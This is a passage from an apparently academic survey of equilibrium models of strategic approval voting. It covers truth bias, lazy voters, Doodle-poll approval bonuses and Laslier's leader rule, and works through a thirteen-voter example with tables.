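Only 8 of the 6,114 equilibria remain, but every candidate still wins in at least one. Seven of the eight involve the coordination problem discussed earlier, in which either two *b*-supporters or three *a*-supporters compromise to stop *c*. The preference for honesty does not determine which group compromises.

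Suppose instead that the honest ballot contains the voter's top two candidates. A voter leaves out the second choice only if adding it would result in a winner the voter likes less.

- Candidate *c* cannot win. An *a*-supporter would lose nothing by adding *b*, so all four would do so, and *b* would have at least seven votes to *c*'s six.
- Candidate *a* cannot win. The *c*-supporters would all add *b*, since any change would be an improvement for them. Candidate *b* would then have at least nine votes, while *a* can have at most seven.
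- When *b* wins, the *a*-supporters and *c*-supporters lose nothing by approving *b*, so *b* gets all thirteen votes. The *b*-supporters can then safely add *a*. This gives one equilibrium, in which everyone votes honestly.

Changing only the cutoff in the honest ballots has changed the forecast from eight equilibria with three possible winners to a single equilibrium that elects *b*.

The three groups could also have different cutoffs. The next table gives the equilibria in admissible ballots for every combination, assuming that voters with the same ranking have the same honest ballot.

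| Honest ballot of *a*-supporters | Honest ballot of *b*-supporters | Honest ballot of *c*-supporters | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* if all are honest | Equilibria | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *c* | 4, 3, 6 | 8 | *a* in 3, *b* in 4, *c* in 1 |
| *a* and *b* | *b* | *c* | 4, 7, 6 | 1 | *b* |
| *a* | *a* and *b* | *c* | 7, 3, 6 | 64 | *a* in 1, *b* in 63 |
| *a* | *b* | *b* and *c* | 4, 9, 6 | 1 | *b* |
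| *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* | *c* | 7, 7, 6 | 0 | none |
| *a* and *b* | *b* | *b* and *c* | 4, 13, 6 | 1 | *b* |
| *a* | *a* and *b* | *b* and *c* | 7, 9, 6 | 1 | *b* |
| *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* | *b* and *c* | 7, 13, 6 | 1 | *b* |

Candidate *b* does well under most combinations, and *c* can win only if every voter's honest ballot names just their favourite. But the number of equilibria ranges from 0 to 64, and the voters' rankings are not enough to choose a row. Under Weber's above-average rule, we would also need their utilities.

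There is no equilibrium when the *a*-supporters and *b*-supporters consider both *a* and *b* worth approving and the *c*-supporters approve only *c*. If all thirteen vote honestly, *a* wins a tie with *b*, and a *b*-supporter can elect *b* by dropping *a*. The voters can then go round in a circle:

| Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | Winner | Next change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 6 | *b* | an *a*-supporter drops *b* | this elects *a* |
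| 6, 6, 6 | *a* | a *b*-supporter drops *a* | this elects *b* |
| 5, 6, 6 | *b* | the *a*-supporter adds *b* again | *b* wins anyway, so honesty costs nothing |
| 5, 7, 6 | *b* | a *b*-supporter adds *a* again | *b* wins anyway, so honesty costs nothing |

The last change returns the scores to those in the first row. Without truth bias, the exchange could stop at 5, 6, 6. Voters who prefer honesty restart it by returning to their longer ballots once the shorter ones no longer help them.

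Even a fixed cutoff leaves part of the forecast open if voters may cast inadmissible ballots. When three *a*-supporters compromise to elect *b*, each could mark *b* alone instead of *a* and *b*. If the honest ballot is *a* alone, neither ballot earns the bonus, and both have the same effect on the winner. The penalty could instead depend on how far a ballot departs from the truth. *Distant Truth*, by Obraztsova, Lev and colleagues, studies a later version of truth bias with penalties for distorting a vote.

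### Truth bias when ballots have a fixed length

Plurality voting needs no cutoff, because every ballot names one candidate and the honest ballot names the favourite. The thirteen voters' truth-biased plurality election has eight equilibria, of which one elects *c*, three elect *a* and four elect *b*. The counts are the same in the approval election where the honest ballot is the favourite alone, and the same groups compromise. The only difference is that voters who compromise under plurality must abandon their favourite, while under approval they add a second name.

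Strong truth bias also reduced the number of equilibria in the plurality simulations by Thompson and colleagues described earlier. Besides the elections with ten voters and five candidates, they ran experiments with three candidates and 3 to 96 voters.

Elkind and colleagues cite these simulations as evidence that truth-biased plurality elections usually have equilibria and that the winners tend to be good for voters overall. But they also prove that a candidate can win even though every voter prefers the same rival. The winner can also have fewer first choices than the candidate who would win if everyone were honest, by a gap that can grow in proportion to the number of voters.

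Obraztsova, Markakis and Thompson describe these equilibria when a fixed order breaks ties. According to Elkind and colleagues' account of their work, every equilibrium with a dishonest vote has a threshold candidate, who would win with one more vote and already has the vote of everyone who ranks them first. If no candidate were that close, a dishonest voter could return to their favourite without changing the result. In the seven equilibria where some of the thirteen voters compromise, the threshold candidate is *c*, who has the votes of all six supporters and loses only on the tie-break.

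If one candidate leads by at least two votes when everyone votes honestly, the honest ballots form an equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues consider such a lead extremely likely when there are many more voters than candidates. The winner can still be unpopular. For example, candidate *c* leads the honest plurality vote among the thirteen voters by exactly two votes.

Both findings carry over to approval voting, as long as each voter's honest ballot is sincere. Suppose *w* leads by two votes and a voter would prefer *r*. This voter's honest ballot cannot include *w* without *r*, so the voter can add *r* or drop *w*, but not both. The lead shrinks by one vote at most, and *w* still wins. In a large election, a forecaster who knew every voter's cutoff could therefore almost always find an equilibrium by adding up the honest ballots.

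Other equilibria may exist, but any voter who casts a dishonest ballot in them must be pivotal. In an electorate of millions, this would require exactly the right number of voters to compromise, as two *b*-supporters or three *a*-supporters do in the small election. Such equilibria are implausible unless voters have some way to coordinate. The honest list is a more natural forecast, but the forecaster still needs the cutoffs to calculate it.

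*Beyond Plurality*, by Obraztsova, Lev and colleagues, extends the analysis to *k*-approval, under which every voter must approve exactly *k* candidates. The honest ballot contains the voter's top *k* candidates. Plurality voting is the case where *k* is 1, and the veto rule is the opposite extreme, where voters approve everyone except one candidate.

They compare candidates' scores in a dishonest equilibrium with their scores under honest ballots. A runner-up here is any candidate who would win with one more vote.

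| Possible change from the honest score | Plurality | Veto | *k*-approval in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gains votes | yes | no | yes |
| Winner loses votes | no | no | no |
| Runner-up gains votes | no | yes | yes |
| Runner-up loses votes | no | yes | yes |

A dishonest plurality voter gives an extra vote to the winner, while a dishonest veto voter takes a vote away from a runner-up. Under *k*-approval in general, each dishonest voter does exactly one of these. Approval voters have the same two reasons to be dishonest. They may add the winner when their honest ballot contains only their favourite, and they may drop a dangerous rival when it contains their top two.

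With three candidates, the veto rule requires everyone to approve two names. The thirteen voters then have one truth-biased equilibrium, in which *b* wins with all thirteen votes. The result is the same under approval voting when everyone's honest ballot contains their top two. For these voters, approval voting with a uniform cutoff therefore gives the same winners as the rule that requires that number of names. Elections in which voters have different cutoffs have no counterpart under either fixed-length rule.

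A fixed ballot length can also force voters to be insincere. Obraztsova and colleagues describe a 2-approval election with five voters, in which ties go to the first candidate in the order *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*.

| Voter | Ranking | Honest ballot | Equilibrium ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* |
| 2 | *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* | *a* and *c* | *a* and *c* |
| 3 | *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* | *c* and *d* | *c* and *d* |
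| 4 | *d*, *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* and *d* | *b* and *d* |
| 5 | *a*, *d*, *b*, *c* | *a* and *d* | *a* and *b* |

If everyone is honest, *a* and *d* tie at three votes and *d* wins. Voter 5 can elect *a* by withholding the vote for *d*, but has to give that vote to someone else, so they approve *b* even though they prefer *d*. Under approval voting, voter 5 could approve *a* alone. Candidate *a* would then win with three votes to two for each rival, and voter 5's ballot would be sincere.

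Truth-biased equilibria do not always exist under plurality or veto. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for both rules, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a particular candidate can win in equilibrium is also NP-complete.

Obraztsova and colleagues found a fast method for the question about a particular candidate *w* under the veto rule, but it works only under two conditions. The candidate immediately after *w* in the tie-breaking order must have at least as many honest votes as *w*, and every voter who does not honestly veto *w* must prefer *w* to that candidate. If either condition fails, the problem is NP-complete again. A forecaster can check every case with thirteen voters and three candidates, but this quickly becomes impractical in larger elections.

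### Honesty that depends on the contest

Strong truth bias requires a fixed honest ballot for each voter. Two other definitions of honesty let the honest ballot depend on the contest the voter faces, so the same voter can honestly approve two candidates in one election and one in another.

Dellis and Oak (2006), in *Approval voting with endogenous candidates*, call their version relative sincerity. They show that it is consistent with the strategic calculus of voting, in which people choose ballots for their expected effect on the result. In their model, people also decide whether to stand as candidates, so the set of candidates is part of the prediction.

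In the first case, policies lie on a line and voters prefer policies closer to their own position. Spoilers are candidates who cannot win but stand in order to change who does. In equilibria without spoilers and with relatively sincere voting, the result is always close to the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, and there are at most two winning positions.

The thirteen voters' rankings fit on a line with *b* in the middle and *a* and *c* at the ends. The median voter is then a *b*-supporter, since four voters are on *a*'s side and six are on *c*'s. A result close to the median would favour *b*, but Dellis and Oak's prediction relies on candidates choosing whether to stand, and here the three candidates are already in the race. The prediction also fails to hold in the general model, where policies need not lie on a line. In that model, approval voting may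 fail to elect the Condorcet winner and can have spoilers, as plurality voting can.

Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, defines honesty by comparing each candidate with what would happen if the voter withheld that vote. A voting rule is fully sincere if it meets two requirements whatever the other voters do:

- A voter is willing to vote for a candidate if and only if they like that candidate at least as much as the result without the vote.
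- A voter would rather add a vote for one candidate than for another if and only if they like the first candidate at least as much.

Wolitzky illustrates the idea with three-candidate approval voting. If everyone else votes for your second choice, the honest ballot might be your favourite alone, because only your favourite would be an improvement. If everyone else votes for your third choice, the honest ballot might be your top two. You can switch between these ballots in response to other people's votes without misrepresenting any preference.

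Ordinary approval voting does not meet Wolitzky's standard, and neither does any other rule that always picks a winner without using chance. When *c* leads by thirteen votes, a voter who dislikes *c* gets the same result whether they approve *c* or someone better. A rule can give every voter a reason to be honest in every situation only if each vote makes some difference to the result.

For rules that depend only on vote totals and have at least three candidates, Wolitzky proves that full sincerity allows just one family of rules. The probability that *x* wins must be

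P(*x*) = [(1 − *g*)P₀(*x*) + *g*V(*x*)] / [1 − *g* + *g*V],

where V(*x*) is the number of votes for *x*, V is the total number of votes for all candidates, P₀(*x*) is the probability that *x* wins if nobody votes, and *g* is above 0 and at most 1. A higher *g* makes the result more responsive to votes. When *g* is 1, each candidate's probability of winning equals their share of the votes. Wolitzky calls this rule random approval voting when voters may approve any set of candidates.

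Suppose the thirteen voters use random approval voting and value their first, second and third choices at 10, 5 and 0. A voter adds their second choice if the lottery without that vote is worth less than 5 to them, which happens exactly when their first choice has fewer votes than their third.

In the only strict equilibrium, the *a*-supporters all add *b*, and everyone else marks only their favourite. The *a*-supporters add *b* because *a* has fewer votes (four) than *c* (six). The *b*-supporters leave out *a* because *b* has more votes (seven) than *c*. The *c*-supporters leave out *b* because *c* has more votes than *a*. With 7 of the 17 votes, *b* has a 41 percent chance of winning, compared with 35 percent for *c* and 24 percent for *a*. There are also equilibria in which all three candidates have six votes and every voter is indifferent about adding their second choice.

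This forecast depends on the voters' utilities as well as their rankings, and even a forecaster who knows both may not get a single prediction from full sincerity. In one of Wolitzky's examples, two voters use random approval voting to choose among four candidates. Voter 1 values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* at 5, 2, 0 and 0, and voter 2 values them at 0, 0, 2 and 5.

| Ballot of voter 1 | Ballot of voter 2 | Value to each voter | Value to a voter who adds or drops their second choice |
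|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *d* | 5/2 | 7/3 |
| *a* and *b* | *c* and *d* | 7/4 | 5/3 |

Both pairs of ballots are strict equilibria, and both voters are better off in the first. But if each voter expects the other to approve two candidates, each does best by approving two as well. All four ballots are honest by Wolitzky's definition, and a small bonus for casting any particular ballot would not move the voters from one equilibrium to the other.

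## Adding a cost or reward for each approval

Strong truth bias can reduce the forecast to a single list of ballots, but only if the forecaster knows which ballot each voter considers honest. If all voters instead prefer short ballots, or all prefer long ones, the forecaster can apply one rule to everyone and needs only their rankings.

A lazy voter prefers short ballots. Their total utility is

utility of the result − ε × number of names marked,

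where ε is too small for the saving to make up for a worse winner. For a voter who likes to approve many candidates, the minus sign becomes a plus.

### The shortest ballot that works

Lee calls a ballot a minimal best response if it is a best response and no other best response approves fewer candidates. Lazy voters always cast such a ballot, so they leave it blank if voting can't improve the result for them.

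When there is one seat and a fixed order breaks ties, a minimal best response approves at most one candidate. Suppose a voter's best response elects *w*. If the voter removes every approval except the one for *w*, then *w* keeps the same score and no rival gains a vote, so *w* still wins. Lazy voters therefore behave as they would in a plurality election where they could abstain.

Equilibria among lazy voters contain very few votes. Lee proves this for elections with *k* seats in two steps.

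- **No loser has any votes.** A voter who marked a loser could delete that name. The same candidates would win, and the ballot would be shorter.
- **No winner has more than one vote.** If a winner had two, one of the voters responsible could delete the name. The winner would still have one vote and every loser would have none, so the same candidates would win.

The total number of votes is therefore at most *k*, however many voters there are. With one seat, either nobody votes or one voter approves one candidate.

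If nobody votes, all the candidates tie at zero and the first in the tie-breaking order wins. Any voter who prefers another candidate could elect that candidate with a single approval. So nobody voting is an equilibrium only if the winner is every voter's favorite.

If one person marks *w*, three conditions must hold:

- *w* is not first in the tie-breaking order, or the voter could abstain and *w* would win anyway.
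- The voter ranks *w* first, since the same single mark could have elected anyone else.
- Everybody prefers *w* to each candidate who comes earlier in the order. Otherwise someone could mark an earlier candidate, who would win the tie at one vote each.

So a candidate can win a lazy equilibrium only if at least one voter ranks them first and all voters prefer them to everyone earlier in the order. At most one candidate can meet this condition, because a candidate who is somebody's favourite rules out everyone later in the order. The forecaster therefore has only one winner to predict when a lazy equilibrium exists.

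### Thirteen lazy voters

The thirteen voters have no lazy equilibrium under any fixed order. The candidate who comes first in the order cannot win in equilibrium because not everyone ranks them first. No other candidate can win either, because every candidate is somebody's favourite, and the first candidate's supporters would change their votes to make their favourite win.

Under the alphabetical rule, the voters can go round in a circle:

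| Votes for *a*, *b*, *c* | Winner | Next change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | *a* | a *c*-supporter marks *c* | this elects *c* |
| 0, 0, 1 | *c* | an *a*-supporter marks *a* | this elects *a* on the tie-break |
| 1, 0, 1 | *a* | the *c*-supporter withdraws their vote | *c* loses anyway |
| 1, 0, 0 | *a* | the *a*-supporter withdraws their vote | *a* wins anyway |

After the last change, all the ballots are blank again. Voters withdraw their approvals when their votes make no difference, but this lets other voters change the result.

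These rankings are typical in having no lazy equilibrium. If thirteen voters each ranked three candidates at random, only about one election in 8,100 would have one.

### Plurality voting and the role of ties

The model comes from work on plurality voting. In *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, Desmedt and Elkind (2010) gave voters a small cost of voting, partly to remove equilibria in which everyone votes for a candidate they all like less than some other candidate. They assumed that a fair lottery breaks ties and that an election with no votes is invalid, which is the worst possible result for everyone.

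They found that a candidate can win outright only if all voters rank that candidate first, and then one person votes and the rest abstain. In every other equilibrium, nobody abstains and the leading candidates share the votes equally. Thirteen votes cannot be split equally between two or three candidates, so the thirteen voters would have no lazy equilibrium in this plurality election either.

A voting cost does not remove every unreasonable equilibrium. In one of Desmedt and Elkind's examples, four voters value *a* at 5. Two of them value *b* at 2 and *c* at 1, and the other two value *b* at 1 and *c* at 2. If the first pair votes for *b* and the second for *c*, then *b* and *c* tie, which is worth 1.5 to each voter. A voter who switches to *a* breaks the tie in favour of their last choice, which is worth 1 to them. The same ballots are a lazy equilibrium under approval voting, because a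 voter who adds *a* gives it only one vote, while *b* and *c* have two each.

Elkind and colleagues compared this lottery with two other tie-breaking rules. The first uses a fixed order, and for it they found the single-winner condition given above, which Lee later derived as a special case of approval voting. The second lets a randomly chosen voter settle the tie. For lazy voters, this leads to the same equilibria as the lottery, except when everyone has the same favourite, since all the voters can then abstain and leave the choice to whoever is drawn. Checking whether a lazy equilibrium exists is easy under a fixed order but NP-complete under either random rule.

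The equilibria also depend on what happens when nobody votes. Elkind and colleagues point out that a fixed tie-breaking order seems to favour its first candidate, yet that candidate cannot win a lazy equilibrium unless everyone ranks them first. This is no longer true if an election without votes is invalid, as Desmedt and Elkind assumed. The thirteen voters then do have lazy equilibria. One *a*-supporter marks *a* and cannot withdraw without invalidating the election, and anyone else who marks *b* or *c* only creates a tie that *a* wins. But by the same argument, *c*, the Condorcet loser, wins if *c* comes first in the order, so the forecast would depend almost entirely on the tie-breaking order and not on the voters' preferences.

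### Can the model describe a real election?

In real elections, far more than one person votes. A defender of the model can reply that the voting cost is only a way to choose among equilibria, and that the model is meant to predict the winner, not the turnout.

The predicted winner is hard to separate from the predicted turnout. Elkind and colleagues describe an election with four voters in which ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. One voter ranks the candidates *b*, *c*, *a* and three rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. In the only lazy equilibrium, the first voter marks *b*, everyone else abstains, and *b* wins. If one *c*-supporter voted, that would only create a tie, which *b* would win. The result is the same with 999 *c*-supporters instead of three. Candidate *b* wins only because all 999 abstain, so a forecaster who rejects the predicted turnout has no reason to accept the predicted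 winner.

Another defence is to assume that only some voters are lazy. Elkind and colleagues also consider "principled" voters, who always vote, and vote honestly. They report that adding such voters makes the most difference when the others are lazy and a fixed order breaks ties. A mixed electorate is more realistic, but the forecaster must then know which voters are principled and, under approval voting, how many names each of them marks.

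Another possibility is that laziness affects only people who have already decided to vote and who cast admissible ballots. They would then vote like truth-biased voters whose honest ballot contains only their favourite, so the election with thirteen voters would again have eight equilibria. The ballots are now believable, but any of the three candidates can win.

Desmedt and Elkind also studied lazy voters who vote one after another and can see the earlier votes, as in a roll call. If each voter correctly anticipates how later voters will respond, an equilibrium always exists. If no voter is indifferent between two results, all equilibria for a given voting order have the same result. With two candidates, the majority's choice wins.

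With three candidates, the Condorcet winner can lose. In one example with seven voters and a fair lottery, three voters rank the candidates *a*, *c*, *b*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. All seven prefer a three-way tie to a certain win for their second choice. Candidate *c* is the Condorcet winner, but *a* and *b* tie for first place. One of the *b*-supporters votes for *a*, their last choice, because this forces the two *c*-supporters to support *b* to stop *a*.

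### Committees and limits on ballot length

Lee uses laziness to study elections with several seats. Many of these elections limit how many candidates a voter may approve. In Zurich's regional government election, for example, seven candidates win seats and voters may approve at most seven.

Whether a limit hurts a voter depends on how many of the winners they care about. In Lee's model, a voter ranks the winners from best to worst, multiplies each winner's utility by a weight for its position, and adds up the results. If all the weights after position *j* are zero, the voter cares only about the *j* winners they like best.

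Such a voter never needs to mark more than *j* names. They can take any best reply and remove every name except those of those *j* winners, who will still win. Nobody can care about more winners than there are seats, so limiting approvals to the number of seats never prevents a voter from casting a best reply.

Limiting voters to fewer approvals than there are seats can do harm. If everyone else abstained, a voter who cared about all seven winners in Zurich might want to choose all seven. Allowing one vote per person in an election for several seats is harmless only if every voter cares about just their favourite winner.

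Lee argues that, despite appearances, this does not justify limits like Zurich's, because it applies to one voter at a time, with the other ballots taken as given. Lee illustrates the effect on equilibrium with an example of three voters, two seats and four candidates. Voter 1 ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and cares only about the better of the two winners. Voters 2 and 3 rank them *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* and care about both winners.

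Lee does not specify a tie-breaking order, so the table assumes *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*. It also assumes that each voter values the candidates at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from most to least preferred, and that voters 2 and 3 add the values of both winners.

| Winners | Ballots | Equilibrium with weak truth bias? | Lazy equilibrium? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | voter 1 marks *a* and *b*; the others abstain | yes | no | 5 |
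| *a* and *c* | voter 1 marks *a*; voter 2 marks *c*; voter 3 abstains | yes | yes | 11 |
| *c* and *d* | voters 2 and 3 mark *c* and *d*; voter 1 abstains | yes | no | 11 |

In the first row, voters 2 and 3 dislike the result, but neither can change it alone because *a* and *b* win all ties. A lazy voter 1 would withdraw both votes, since *a* and *b* also win if nobody votes. Voter 2 could then elect *c* and *d*. The only committee that lazy voters can elect in equilibrium is *a* and *c*.

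Lee concludes that when voters have weak truth bias and outnumber the candidates, there is always an equilibrium, but it may elect a poor committee. With lazy voters there is often no equilibrium, but when there is one, the winners are closer to what voters want. Lee defines a voter's ideal candidates as their top *j*, where *j* is the number of winners they care about. If all the weights up to position *j* are positive, a lazy equilibrium elects either all the voters' ideal candidates or only ideal candidates. In the example, the ideal candidates are *a*, *c* and *d*, so *b* cannot win.

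Whether a lazy equilibrium exists depends on the tie-breaking order too. Under the alphabetical rule, the same three voters have none. Once voter 2 marks *c* and *d* to elect both, voter 1 marks *a*, who takes *d*'s seat. Voter 2 then drops *d*, and voter 1 drops *a*, who can now win the second seat without any votes. Voter 2 can then mark *d* again, which restarts the cycle.

The example supports laziness less than it seems to, because Lee compares the lazy result only with *a* and *b*. Voters with truth bias can also elect *a* and *c*, or *c* and *d*, which has the same total utility on these numbers. Being somebody's ideal candidate is also a weak standard, since *b* meets it in the election with 999 *c*-supporters.

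Lee warns that limiting ballot length, like raising voting costs, may push voters towards short ballots and so make elections unstable. A limit can also keep voters from voting honestly, since those allowed only one name must abandon their favourite to support a compromise candidate.

The argument about instability is weaker, because a limit does not give anyone a reason to abstain. A limit of one name turns the thirteen-voter election into a plurality election, which has equilibria both with and without truth bias. These equilibria disappear only when voters also prefer not to vote.

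### Extra approvals in Doodle polls

Some voters may prefer to approve more options than they need to. Researchers have looked for this behaviour on Doodle, an online service for scheduling meetings. The organiser lists possible time slots, and each participant marks the ones that suit them. This is approval voting if the group picks the slot with the most marks.

In *Strategic voting behavior in doodle polls*, Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015) analysed all of the more than 340,000 Doodle polls that users in the United States created between July and September 2011. The data include over 14 million votes from 2 million participants, about six participants per poll. In open polls, participants can see the earlier responses. In hidden polls, only the organiser can see everyone's votes (Doodle, *Why can I not see the votes in a hidden group poll*).

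Participants approved more slots in open polls than in hidden ones, and *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2019) describes the difference as statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, *Approval Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, Zou and his coauthors report that participants in open polls were more likely to approve slots that were very popular or very unpopular. Slots of medium popularity received about as many approvals in both kinds of poll.

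The extra votes for popular slots could come from participants coordinating on a time that already has support. Votes for unpopular slots are harder to explain as attempts to affect the result, because those slots have little chance of winning. Zou and colleagues propose that participants want to seem cooperative, so they approve the slots they like and add a few that look safe because hardly anyone else has chosen them. Data simulated from this "social voting" model showed a similar pattern.

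The researchers did not assign polls to be open or hidden, and people may use the two kinds for different events. But if participants in open polls just had more free time, we would expect slots of medium popularity to gain votes as well.

### A bonus for each approval

Zou and colleagues describe how participants vote without deriving this behaviour from their preferences. Obraztsova, Polukarov and colleagues (2017), in *Doodle Poll Games*, try to fill the gap with a secondary preference. In their model, a participant's total utility is

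utility of the result + β × min(number of slots marked, κ),

where β is a small bonus and κ is a cap on the number of slots that earn it. They keep β below 1/*m* times the smallest difference in utility between two slots that a participant does not value equally.

Suppose first that there is no cap and a fixed order breaks ties. If *w* wins in equilibrium, everyone must have approved *w*, because anyone who had not could add *w* and collect the bonus without changing the result. Everyone must also have approved each candidate after *w* in the order, since those candidates lose a tie with *w*. Candidates before *w* would win a tie, so each must have exactly one vote fewer than *w*.

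The thirteen voters cannot satisfy these conditions. At most two approvals could be missing, so at least eleven voters would have to approve all three candidates. Any of them who did not rank *w* first could elect their favourite by withdrawing their approval of the other two. All eleven would therefore need to have *w* as their favourite, but no candidate is the favourite of more than six voters. These voters therefore have no equilibrium with a reward for every approval, just as they have none with a cost.

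The outcome is very different if voters use only admissible ballots:

| Secondary preference | Equilibria with any ballots | Equilibria with admissible ballots | Winners with admissible ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| shorter ballots | 0 | 8 | *a* in 3, *b* in 4, *c* in 1 |
| longer ballots, without a cap | 0 | 1 | *b* |

Voters who prefer long admissible ballots vote the same way as truth-biased voters whose honest ballot contains their top two candidates, so *b* wins. A forecaster who assumes voters cast admissible ballots still has to know whether they prefer short or long ones.

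Obraztsova and colleagues reject the version without a cap as a model of Doodle polls. When there are many more participants than slots, an equilibrium is very unlikely to exist unless nearly everyone has the same slot among their favourites. Under a fixed order, in any equilibrium that does exist, all participants or all but one approve every slot. Real polls do not look like this. Obraztsova and colleagues therefore add the cap, arguing that someone who has approved a reasonable number of slots already seems cooperative and gains little by approving more.

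### Why the cap also needs mistakes

There are again many equilibria when the cap is at least two below the number of slots. Everyone can approve the same slot and spread their remaining approvals so that no other slot comes close to winning. No participant can then change the winner or earn a larger bonus, so this is an equilibrium even if everyone dislikes the winning slot.

The bonus also doesn't determine which extra slots a participant should approve. Approving any slot that cannot win earns the same bonus, whether the slot is a few votes behind or has no votes. The observed preference for unpopular slots therefore needs another explanation.

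Obraztsova and colleagues find one in a version of trembling-hand perfection, the requirement behind the perfect equilibria described earlier. Their version specifies the pattern of mistakes. Each participant assumes that the others may wrongly mark or omit any slot, independently and with the same small probability δ. With *m* slots, the chance that someone's ballot differs from their intention in a particular set of *d* slots and no others is δᵈ(1 − δ)ᵐ⁻ᵈ.

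Take a poll with seven participants and five days, in which ties go to the earlier day and the cap is three. One participant wants Monday and is indifferent among the other days. The other six intend to vote as follows:

| Day | Votes from the other six | Score if the participant marks it | Mistakes needed for it to beat Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 6 | |
| Tuesday | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 4 | 3 |
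| Thursday | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Friday | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The participant marks Monday and can earn the bonus for two more days. Without mistakes, all four remaining days are equally safe. When mistakes are possible, marking Tuesday is the riskiest choice, because two mistakes would be enough to make it win. If δ is small, two mistakes are far more likely than five or six, so the participant adds Thursday and Friday. They stop at three days because a fourth would increase the risk without earning anything.

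Obraztsova and colleagues prove that this reasoning works in general for participants who sort slots into good and bad, when a fixed order breaks ties and the cap is at least two below the number of slots. A participant approves every good slot, even if there are more good slots than the cap. If there are fewer, the participant adds the least popular safe slots until they reach the cap or run out of safe slots. If a bad slot will win anyway, all the bad slots count as safe.

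If participants might make mistakes, it is also no longer an equilibrium for everyone to approve a slot they all dislike and leave out one they all like, because the good slot might need one more vote. To find an equilibrium that survives mistakes, one can start with everyone approving only their good slots and let the participants revise their ballots in turn.

The model explains the extra votes for unpopular slots better than those for popular ones. In the model, participants approve all their good slots whether or not they can see other people's votes, so they have no reason to approve more of the popular slots in an open poll. The proof also does not cover voters who distinguish three or more levels, such as the thirteen voters.

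The model assumes that all participants vote at once, although in an open poll they respond one after another. Obraztsova and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that anyone can return and change their response, but they acknowledge that many participants seem not to, and that people tend to approve more slots the later they join.

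## Using uncertainty about other voters instead

In the capped Doodle model, participants who allow for mistakes have a reason to mark some safe slots rather than others. Uncertainty might also determine the rest of the ballot. A voter who sees even a tiny chance of deciding a close race is rarely indifferent between two ballots, so they may not need a preference for honest or short ones. But they have to judge which races are likely to be close, which depends on how everyone else votes.

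### Beliefs that the scores bear out

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, look for beliefs and ballots that support each other. Their equilibrium has four parts:

1. All voters share a belief about how likely each pair of candidates is to be in a close race for first place.
2. Each voter casts the ballot with the highest expected utility, given that belief. With three candidates, the inequality given earlier tells them whether to add their second choice.
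3. The ballots add up to a score for each candidate.
4. The scores justify the belief. If *x* scores higher than *y*, voters must think a close race between *x* and any third candidate much more likely than one between *y* and that candidate.

The fourth requirement is called the ordering condition. Myerson and Weber prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists.

Weber illustrates the idea with a divided majority. Thirty percent of voters value candidates 1, 2 and 3 at 10, 9 and 0 respectively, another 30 percent at 9, 10 and 0, and the other 40 percent at 0, 0 and 10. Approval voting has three equilibria in this example.

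| Most likely close race | Who marks a second name | Scores of 1, 2, 3 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | everyone in the second group adds 1 | 60, 30, 40 |
| 2 and 3 | everyone in the first group adds 2 | 30, 60, 40 |
| 1 and 2 | a third of each of the first two groups | 40, 40, 40 |

In the first equilibrium, the second group also approves candidate 1 to stop candidate 3. The first group does not approve candidate 2, because if candidate 2 did come into contention, it would probably be against the leader, candidate 1. No voter is indifferent, even though any single vote is unlikely to change the outcome.

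In the third equilibrium, voters in the first group are again indifferent about whether to add candidate 2 to their ballots. Adding candidate 2 may lose such a voter 1 unit of utility in a race between 1 and 2, or gain them 9 in a race between 2 and 3. The two effects cancel out only if voters think the first race is nine times as likely as the second. The equilibrium also requires exactly a third of these indifferent voters to approve two candidates.

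Under plurality voting, the same electorate has an equilibrium in which candidate 3 is the only likely winner. Approval voting has no such equilibrium, so uncertainty about other voters rules out the worst result under approval voting, but it does not determine which half of the majority compromises.

### The leader rule

Myerson and Weber assume that candidates with higher expected scores are more likely to be in a close race for first place. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, tries to derive this from errors in recording votes. In his model, each vote has the same small, independent chance of going unrecorded. Voters know roughly what scores to expect, but the errors could let an unexpected candidate win.

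As the electorate grows, every close race becomes less likely, but some become unlikely much faster than others. Laslier argues that when a voter considers any one candidate, a single race eventually outweighs all the others, however strongly the voter feels about them. The voter's decision then has two parts:

- The likeliest close race is between the expected leader and the expected runner-up. The voter marks whichever of the two they prefer and leaves out the other.
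- For any other candidate, the likeliest close race is against the leader. The voter marks that candidate if they prefer them to the leader.

Under the leader rule, a voter approves every candidate she prefers to the expected leader, *x*₁, and also approves *x*₁ if she prefers it to the expected runner-up, *x*₂. Her cutoff always falls just above or just below the leader, so her ballot is sincere. To apply the rule, she needs only a ranking of the candidates and a guess about who will finish first and second.

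Laslier's example of a voting error comes from Florida in the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush's certified margin over Al Gore there was 537 votes, and 97,421 people voted for Ralph Nader. Under approval voting, a Nader supporter who preferred Gore to Bush and expected those two to lead would have marked both Nader and Gore, whether they expected Bush or Gore to win.

We can apply the rule to the thirteen voters by imagining that each stands for a million people with the same ranking. A forecaster can then try every possible expectation about first and second place.

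| Expected first and second | *a*-supporters mark | *b*-supporters mark | *c*-supporters mark | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | Actual first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, *c* | *a* and *b* | *b* | *c* | 4, 7, 6 | *b*, *c* |
| *b*, *a* | *a* | *b* | *b* and *c* | 4, 9, 6 | *b*, *c* |
| *a*, *b* | *a* | *b* | *b* and *c* | 4, 9, 6 | *b*, *c* |
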